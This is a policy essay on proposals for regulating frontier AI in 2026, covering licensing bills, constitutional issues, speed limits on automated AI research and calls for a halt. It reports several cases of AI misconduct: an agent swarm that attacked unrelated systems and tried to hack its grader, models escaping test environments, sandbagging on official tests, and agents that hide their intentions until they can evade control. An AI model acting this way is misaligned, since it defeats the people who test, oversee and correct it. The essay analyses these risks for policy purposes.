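While Anthropic was asking for a new law, the administration was developing a form of approval without one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity at the start of June, a few days before House members released the Great American AI Act. The order's reviews of new models were voluntary, in keeping with a White House that, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

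Two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, including Fable 5. A service open to anyone with an account has no quick way to tell who is a foreigner, which helps explain why the restriction also cut off the American public's access to Fable 5.

After that, companies had a strong reason to submit their next models for review, whether or not the law required it, because they had seen the government take a competitor's product off the market. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing a bill to license frontier models as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's existing approach. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

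This shows that a government can act quickly against a model if it wants to, but the arrangement has few of the other merits of licensing. Developers cannot prepare for a test that nobody has published, or know whether officials will treat a rival the same way. Export controls are also a poor tool because they concern foreigners, while an American with the right model could make a pathogen at home. And the arrangement depends on the attitude of whoever is in the White House.

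### The bills in Congress

The early proposals in Congress would have given the government power to stop a dangerous model without making every model wait for approval. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the act would license the private organisations that check developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act would also create a public register of large frontier developers and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether those organisations were still independent.

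In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different combination, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Their draft combined a duty of care with a government power to block unsafe models, and a company could have challenged a block in federal court. The duty of care would have obliged developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty leaves the company to work out what precautions it needs, usually knowing that a court may judge them later. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests.

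In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government could not block a model over automated AI research, the fourth area on Amodei's list.

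Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

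Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework. This is partly true, since the framework had listed court enforcement among its options. But the framework had also suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and had opposed preemption without a rigorous federal regime. The October draft required no such licences and would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim credits the draft for its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. He thinks its weaknesses arose because a capricious government had targeted Anthropic and the company wanted to protect itself. The June order makes that explanation believable, but it does not make the draft a good law for restraining AI developers, including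 Anthropic.

The proposals under consideration by early December were stronger. In September, Senator Adam Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and on 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except where it refers to the July version of FRONTIER.

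| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators embedded in companies |
| **What needs approval** | Each advanced model, before release | No general licence | No general licence, but testing before internal use or release |
| **Safety standards** | Release depends on approval | No binding federal standards | Binding standards set by government |
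| **Power to halt** | Government can refuse or block a model | Government can block a model; the July version also reached internal models | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This complements the testing, because developers would still have a reason to fix problems that the evaluators missed, at least if they could pay for the damage.

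MONITOR is the only one of the three that creates a full licence, but that does not make it the strictest. Its testers are private bodies, while SAFE puts government staff inside the company and holds models to government-written standards. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest for these reasons, and because it would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. SAFE's sponsors describe this power more narrowly, as an emergency power that would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such a power would be much less useful against a model with worrying test results than against one already causing trouble. For models with worrying results, SAFE relies on its ordinary standards, most of which would not apply until 18 months after the law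 passed.

### Models that nobody outside the company can use

A company may use a new model to write code, run experiments and work on its own computer systems for weeks or months before releasing it. A licence that covers only release does not apply during that time, so it cannot prevent an incident in testing. Jacobs justified her bill partly by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

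Approval before release can make this problem worse. If a company expects a long review or a refusal, it has more reason to keep its best model for itself. The public would then lose the model's benefits but still bear much of the risk, and outsiders would know less about what the most advanced models could do.

The bills differ on how they treat models used inside the company. SAFE would require testing before internal use, and the July version of FRONTIER would have allowed emergency orders against internal models, but MONITOR's licence applies to release. Anthropic's framework would have companies report on internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. The framework does not make clear whether an order against "deployment" would also stop the company's own staff from using such a model.

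Extending a licence to internal use is difficult in practice because nobody can test a model without running it. A workable rule would let the company run a new model in isolation for testing, and require approval before the model does real work or gets access to important systems. The line between testing and real work would sometimes be unclear, since an experiment on whether a model can do AI research may produce useful AI research. Embedded evaluators would help because they could see which was happening. Requiring approval before training would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to rely on predictions about the model.

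### Constitutional limits

The American constitution restricts how a licence can work, and the most serious objection is that licensing may violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. A licence that people need before they can speak is a "prior restraint", which courts distrust because officials could use it to censor. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of language models counts as speech, so it is unclear whether this doctrine applies to AI models.

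Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the parts of a model differently. In the 1990s an academic, Daniel Bernstein, challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software. A federal court held that his source code was a form of expression, though the ruling never became binding nationally. Because people read and discuss source code, Mark and Scher think training algorithms probably have some protection as speech. They think the weights probably have none, because weights are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads. The text a model writes for a user is probably protected as the user's own speech.

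If a court did treat an approval regime as a prior restraint, the regime could survive with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. The last safeguard conflicts with the view of licensing supporters that the developer should carry the burden of proof. Congress could partly reconcile the two by requiring the developer to submit a safety case and test results with its application, and requiring the government to defend any refusal in court. But the government might lose when the evidence was inconclusive, and those are the cases in which supporters most want a licence to be required.

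The government has an easier task if the rule is "content-neutral", meaning it does not depend on the ideas or subjects expressed. A court might not then insist on the four safeguards, and the government has to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest. Courts have accepted interests as ordinary as road safety and saving energy. A requirement to test whether a model can break into a network or copy itself looks like a rule about conduct, so it may qualify as content-neutral.

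Tests for biological weapons are harder to defend on this ground, because the danger lies in what the text says. A court might require the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few laws meet. Mark and Scher think the testing rule could meet it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without making the government prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find loss of control too abstract to count as a compelling interest. That was a reasonable fear in September 2025, but the government's lawyers can now cite the incidents of summer 2026.

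Critics can reply that conduct and speech cannot be separated in a language model, because nearly all its actions begin as text. Training a model to pass a safety test can also change what it says about unrelated subjects, so a regulator could affect political speech without intending to, and a hostile one could do so on purpose. Narrow, published tests reduce this danger, as would Anthropic's suggestion that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards.

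Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing regime needs a new statute, because under the "major questions" doctrine an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. They consider due process objections weaker, but advise Congress to define when a developer acquires a legal right to its approval. The regulator can refuse approval more freely before that point. Afterwards it may owe the company notice and a hearing before it revokes the approval, so the statute would need an exception for emergencies in which a hearing would take too long.

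## Continue, but under limits on speed

A licence covers one model at a time, so it works well only if examiners can finish reviewing one model before the next arrives. Suppose a thorough review takes six weeks. That is a modest delay if a company builds a major new model once a year. But if its AI models do the research and produce a comparable advance every three weeks, the company will have replaced the model twice by the time the review ends. A law could forbid the company to use the newer models until they too had passed, but the pace of progress would then depend on how many examiners the agency had hired, not on how fast it is safe to go.

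Supporters of speed limits want the law to limit how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it, a policy usually called pacing. A series of models could each pass its own review and still arrive too quickly for users, companies and researchers to keep up. Users find some of a model's faults only after months of work with it. Hospitals and power companies need time to fix the software flaws that a new model exposes, and safety researchers learn how to control the next generation partly by studying the present one.

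### From the employees' letter to a waiting period

On 28 July 2026, employees of companies that build frontier models published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. The number later passed 1,300. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder pointed out, it did not ask for a pause.

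The employees turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a collective slowdown avoids this, but only if each company and country can check that the others are keeping to it. The letter was vague about when anybody should slow down. In its endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

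Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for limits on speed now and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

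He also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because he didn't see what anybody would do with the extra time. He thought the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those faults directly, and he believes that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed first embedding evaluators in each company, then having democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and finally trying to include authoritarian governments.

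At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but his outline is stricter than the bill Anthropic had circulated in October. That bill would have overridden three states' AI laws, but Amodei now wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release.

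The speed limit is the most original of the five. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from mundane help, such as writing code to filter training data, to full self-improvement. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. In the meantime, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

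### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period slows research only to the extent that the newest model is better at research than the one before it. Suppose new models double a company's research speed every two months. A two-month wait then halves its speed at any given moment. If the doubling takes a year, the same wait reduces its speed by about 11%. The rule therefore slows fast progress much more than slow progress, which is a good property for a safety measure. People who doubt that AI will ever rapidly accelerate its own development also have less reason to oppose the rule, because on their view it would change little.

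A 60-day wait seems too short for Amodei's purpose. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might advance. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The company loses little time because it continues working with its best older model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, so the two estimates are not independent. Both are well short of the extra year or two that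 Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic's commitment to 14-day waits drew harsher criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He likens the offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Lifland, however, calls the commitment non-negligible and useful as practice. That seems fairer for an experiment by one company, since a much longer wait would mostly have given the lead to competitors that had made no such commitment.

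### What a regulator would have to see

A waiting period is one of several possible speed limits. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, set out four options, and California's legislators have since proposed a direct cap on research compute. These limits differ most in what a regulator must observe to enforce them.

| Instrument | Example | What the regulator must observe | How a company might get round it |
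|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on research compute** | A maximum percentage for research that improves frontier models | How the company divides its compute | Label research as something else, or have another firm do it |
| **Minimum shares** | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Whether the customers are real outsiders, and whether the safety work is published | Buy useful training data back from customers |
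| **Waiting period** | 60 to 90 days, or nine months | Which model does each piece of research | Use a smaller model that the rule exempts |
| **Risk ceiling** | 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Put pressure on the assessors |
| **Pause** | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Stockpile data and ideas for the restart |

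The pause is the simplest to enforce, because an auditor does not have to decide what any piece of research is for. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap until the government can run something better.

Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research still lets companies earn money and do some research. But safety research and capability research overlap, and a company can tell them apart better than any inspector. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share, so that a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies would then keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The project suggests starting with a share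 of about 5% and raising it to 25% once the publication rules work. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data, because otherwise a friendly customer could do their research for them.

The project's example of a waiting period was nine months, far longer than Amodei's. Auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The public would usually get each model before its developer could use it for research, which reverses the present order. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

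A risk ceiling is the only one of these instruments that limits danger directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access to a company would estimate the risk from its operations over a coming period, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates. A company could meet the cap by slowing down, but also by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, paying for better monitoring or choosing a safer design. The AI Futures Project considered this the best regime if done well. But assessors can be wrong, companies would lobby them, and a hostile official could use a subjective estimate to punish a company the government disliked. Compute shares leave less room for such abuse because everyone can check the same number. By December the group had concluded that such ceilings were not the right way to pace AI development for the moment, and Lifland preferred compute caps.

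A constant cap on research compute has a different weakness, which the project acknowledged. It delays progress mostly while models are still fairly weak, but delay is more valuable later, when the risks are larger and AI models can help more with safety work. More of the delay from a waiting period comes at that later stage, which is a good argument for using both.

### The SAFE AI Act and California's SB 27

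The SAFE AI Act would give the US government the broadest version of this power. Its draft text, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

To enforce a limit on capabilities, CAISI would need a measure that companies could not manipulate, and it would have to test models that companies have not released. A developer might train a model to do badly on the official test so that its progress looked slower. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could usually detect this, for example by briefly training the model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. Inputs such as compute are easier to count, but they are a less reliable guide to what the resulting model can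 do.

Even if Congress passed the law in January 2027, the draft's 18-month delay means that limits under this power might start too late to slow the automation of AI research. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

California's SB 27 would start much sooner. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced it on 7 December 2026. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers may devote to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also impose a waiting period after a company last changed a frontier model's weights. During that period, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it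 to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve the company's designs or training methods.

These rules would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Each would have to report monthly how it divided its compute among reducing risks, research and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety.

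The bill leaves blank both the percentage and the length of the wait. These are its most important terms, because a generous cap would change nothing and a strict one would come close to a pause.

The AI Futures Project supports SB 27 and has advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. But in *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) doubt that the present text would do enough. They mainly object that the waiting period and the cap cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms improve quickly, so a company might train a new model just under the threshold that does research better than the older, larger model it would otherwise have to use. The company could then obey the rule and lose almost nothing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption. This looks like the most urgent repair, since a company could exploit the gap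 openly and legally.

They also fear that the bill may come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put his median date for an AI system as good as the best human researchers at May 2027, one month after the rules would begin. The other authors' medians fell later that year. These are among the earlier forecasts in the field, but a legislature that waited for agreement on the date would probably act after it had passed.

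Enforcement would be weak at first. Until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began, nobody would independently verify the compute reports, and the regulator could not audit the companies itself. Each developer could count its operations by whichever method gave the lowest figure for research. It could also let a start-up do research with its newest model and later acquire the results. In August the project had suggested that whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a limit on compute if the penalties were harsh. SB 27 has only civil penalties, and it also leaves blank the percentage of revenue that would set the largest fines.

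Lifland and colleagues still think the bill could gain as much as a year, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. A proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, might also interfere. It would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years, and Newsweek noted in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* that it could conflict with parts of the Californian package.

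### Limits that wait for a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster innovation, accepts part of the argument for pacing but wants a narrower policy. It divides the July letter into three claims, namely that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would be seriously dangerous, and that the ability to pace is a good response. It finds empirical support for the first. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, and in one open-ended safety project Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The second and third claims rest more on qualitative argument, although IFP considers the danger plausible enough to justify preparation.

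IFP objects that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and that slowing AI would also delay cures and economic growth. It instead proposes an if-then commitment, a promise to take a particular measure if a particular warning sign appears. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand their effects.

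AI might still advance much faster under this scheme than it does now. The pace IFP wants to avoid is an advance as large as Claude Mythos Preview every day. IFP also argues that preparation protects innovation, because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres. Its 23 recommendations are more about being able to act than about what the limits should be. They include at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing.

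This approach is attractive because it gives up little if automated research turns out to be harmless, and people who disagree about the future might still agree on a threshold. But IFP does not say what the threshold should be, and somebody would have to notice that a company had crossed it. The AI Futures Project sees this problem in its own preferred plan, which is to begin aggressive pacing when AI can fully automate software engineering. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached that milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Progress would be fastest just when officials needed to decide, so they would need to have measurements running and a response settled well before the threshold.

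### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

Speed limits usually come with promises that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay will not be long enough for a rival to take the lead. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to find out when a regulator can keep both promises.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). The probability is lower than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. With a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. A monthly ceiling that looks strict can still permit a large total risk. If three companies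 each run a hazard of 0.01 a month for 30 months, H is 0.9 and the probability is 59%.

Gan takes most of the inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project. The period runs from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Competition from a rival limits the leader's delay to about 12 months. Capability grows slowly at first, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger arises. An agency that reviewed models one by one would have to make most of its important decisions in those three months.

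Safety research reduces the hazard of every later model. The calculation of how much research a ceiling requires has four steps:

1. Without any protection from safety research, the final model has a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. Reducing it by that factor takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2 to the power of 5.8 is about 57.
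3. If companies put all their compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (the figures here are rounded).
4. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 times, as productive as Gan assumes.

If safety research is only half as productive, the work takes 34 months and the company cannot keep both promises under any rule. Even 0.57 of the assumed productivity may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building better models. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy, and considers one in which the company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its full-speed development schedule a year late. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving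 the rest for more safety research. Under this policy, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model does not show whether any policy would work.

Customers pay for this. Gan measures the cost as the share of the value of AI services that they lose over five years.

| Policy | Safety productivity it needs | Five-year services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
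|---|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | Makes no promise | None | 75% |
| **A year of safety research, then all spare compute to safety** | 0.69 | 13% | 8% at a productivity of 0.69, 2% at 1 |
| **7.5 months of safety research, then spare compute shared with customers** | 1 | 4.1% | 8% |

The five-year figures don't show how much customers would lose in the early years. Under the year-long policy they would get nothing for 30 months, and even the milder policy would deprive them of about half of the services of the first two years. Few governments would survive cutting off a technology that their voters and businesses used every day, so the milder policy is more realistic. But a regulator can promise that policy only if it knows that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

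Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the model's inputs are judgments. Gan derives the figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, and assumes that a year's pause would have the same effect. The model's result that a year of safety research is valuable therefore partly repeats that guess. The 75% is also well above most estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Using a lower figure does not change the productivity that the promises require, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

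The results also assume that what researchers learn from today's models will still help protect against much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applies by the end of the period, the year-long policy fails even at the assumed productivity. Amodei reasonably argues that research on current models teaches far more than research on the models of 2023 did, but his argument doesn't show what fraction of that knowledge will still apply to stronger models.

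### If safety research disappoints

The model is more useful for comparing kinds of rule than for its percentages. A cap on research compute fixes the dates at which capabilities arrive, and the risk then depends on how well safety research goes. A risk ceiling instead limits the danger and lets the delay grow. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the ceiling in Gan's scenario causes 25 months of delay instead of 12, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. A government that feared a rival would be unlikely to tolerate such delays and would probably raise the ceiling.

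A worse problem with compute rules is that slowing down can increase the danger. Some of the risk comes from each step to a stronger model, which a slower pace does not change. The rest comes from operating dangerous models, and at a slower pace companies operate each one for longer. In Gan's scenario, holding research to 7.7% of compute stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A long lag on the models used for research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes at the end, when the models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project likes a lag because it adds time late, so whether it helps depends on whether late safety research is as productive as the group hopes.

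A 12-month pause at the start does better, lowering the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the first models are relatively safe and companies resume with more compute and pass through the later stages faster. That result assumes that advancing faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which is doubtful. A sudden burst of progress after a pause is one of the main worries about pauses.

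All this makes a strong case for combining a speed limit with a minimum share for safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposed and as SB 27 would allow California to do. A safety share could also help without a speed limit. Gan (2026) calculates in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how much each uses. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that less would be lost by taking the compute from capability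 research.

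## Stop at a set line until safety is shown and the public agrees

A speed limit delays superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, but the delay helps only if safety researchers use it well. Supporters of a halt doubt that a year or two would be enough. They would stop development short of superintelligence and let it continue only once someone has shown that this is safe. The best-known version of the proposal also requires the public to agree. Häggström, who compares AI development to driving in fog, thinks the driver should stop the car.

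### The case for stopping

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the case in detail and attach a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Their argument needs four premises:

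1. A superintelligent system that nobody controlled could kill everyone or permanently take power away from humanity.
2. Nobody knows how to build one that would stay under control, or how to show that somebody had.
3. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce one.
4. People who want to expose everyone to such a risk must first show that it is acceptable.

If all four are true, no regulator could honestly license the development of superintelligence, and governments have to stop companies well before they reach it.

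The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This makes superintelligence dangerous by definition, but it doesn't show that AI companies are close to building it or that it would destroy humanity. On those points, Scher and colleagues rely partly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The survey shows that worry is common among people who know the technology, but it doesn't measure the risk itself.

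The evidence about control comes from much weaker systems. Nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Models still cheat at tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach in the Hugging Face incident, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

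Amodei has the best objection here. He thinks the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. AI models could also do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that early models may be too weak to solve the problem, while models strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. This is a good reason for doubt but not a proof, since there may be a range in which models are useful for safety research and still controllable. Nobody has shown whether this range exists.

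Because nobody knows where the danger begins, the draft sets its limit low. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the draft's limit. The obvious objection is that this would outlaw training many systems that have done little harm. The limit would also not be enough by itself, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable, and forbids anyone to fund, teach or publish it. Its authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

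An if-then commitment would avoid these costs by waiting for a warning sign. Scher and colleagues reply that no reliable method predicts when a dangerous ability will appear. They add that once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. The same would be true of a model that could do much of AI research by itself. This is a strong argument for stopping early, but it now creates a problem for their own draft, which mainly restricts training. Companies are close to automating AI research, so a halt today might need the more invasive controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

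Sanders stated the burden-of-proof premise when he told the Senate that the fears might be misplaced, but "I would rather be safe than sorry" (reported in Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But delay can also kill people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt lasting decades could cause many more deaths like this. Supporters can answer that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is true, but it cannot justify giving up decades of new medicines to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. The premise therefore needs an estimate of the risk, and its force depends on how seriously one takes the evidence about control.

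Consent is a separate reason for putting the burden on developers. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a supporter of prohibition, argues that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the gains. Consent would matter even if the risk were fairly small, because people object when strangers impose a risk of death on them that they might choose to take themselves.

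### Systems that no test could clear

A stricter form of the second premise is that for some systems nobody could produce the evidence, even in principle. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short paper in *Science*. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Gillian Hadfield, who helped design the regulatory markets described earlier.

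The paper concerns long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to choose the plan that best serves a goal over a long period. If developers train an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold, a capable enough agent has a reason to stop people from interfering, because that would secure the reward permanently. It also has a reason to behave well until it can succeed.

This makes testing nearly useless. If the examiners give the agent no real chance to escape their control, they learn little about what it would do with one. If they do give it a real chance, the test may cause the disaster. An agent that recognises the test can also behave well until it is over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would estimate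 which resources could produce dangerous abilities, so they could act before an agent was finished.

The argument depends on tests being the only evidence. If researchers learned to read an agent's goals from its internal workings, they could judge it without giving it a chance to escape. The proposal also looks broader now than it did in 2024, because AI agents can carry out much longer tasks. A rule against capable long-term planners might soon cover the main products of every frontier company.

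### How each halt would end

The first widely supported call for a halt was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. During that time, companies and outside experts would write shared protocols to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote supported this standard by citing the OECD's AI principles, under which systems need only pose no "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker test, because an operation can be a reasonable risk without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause.

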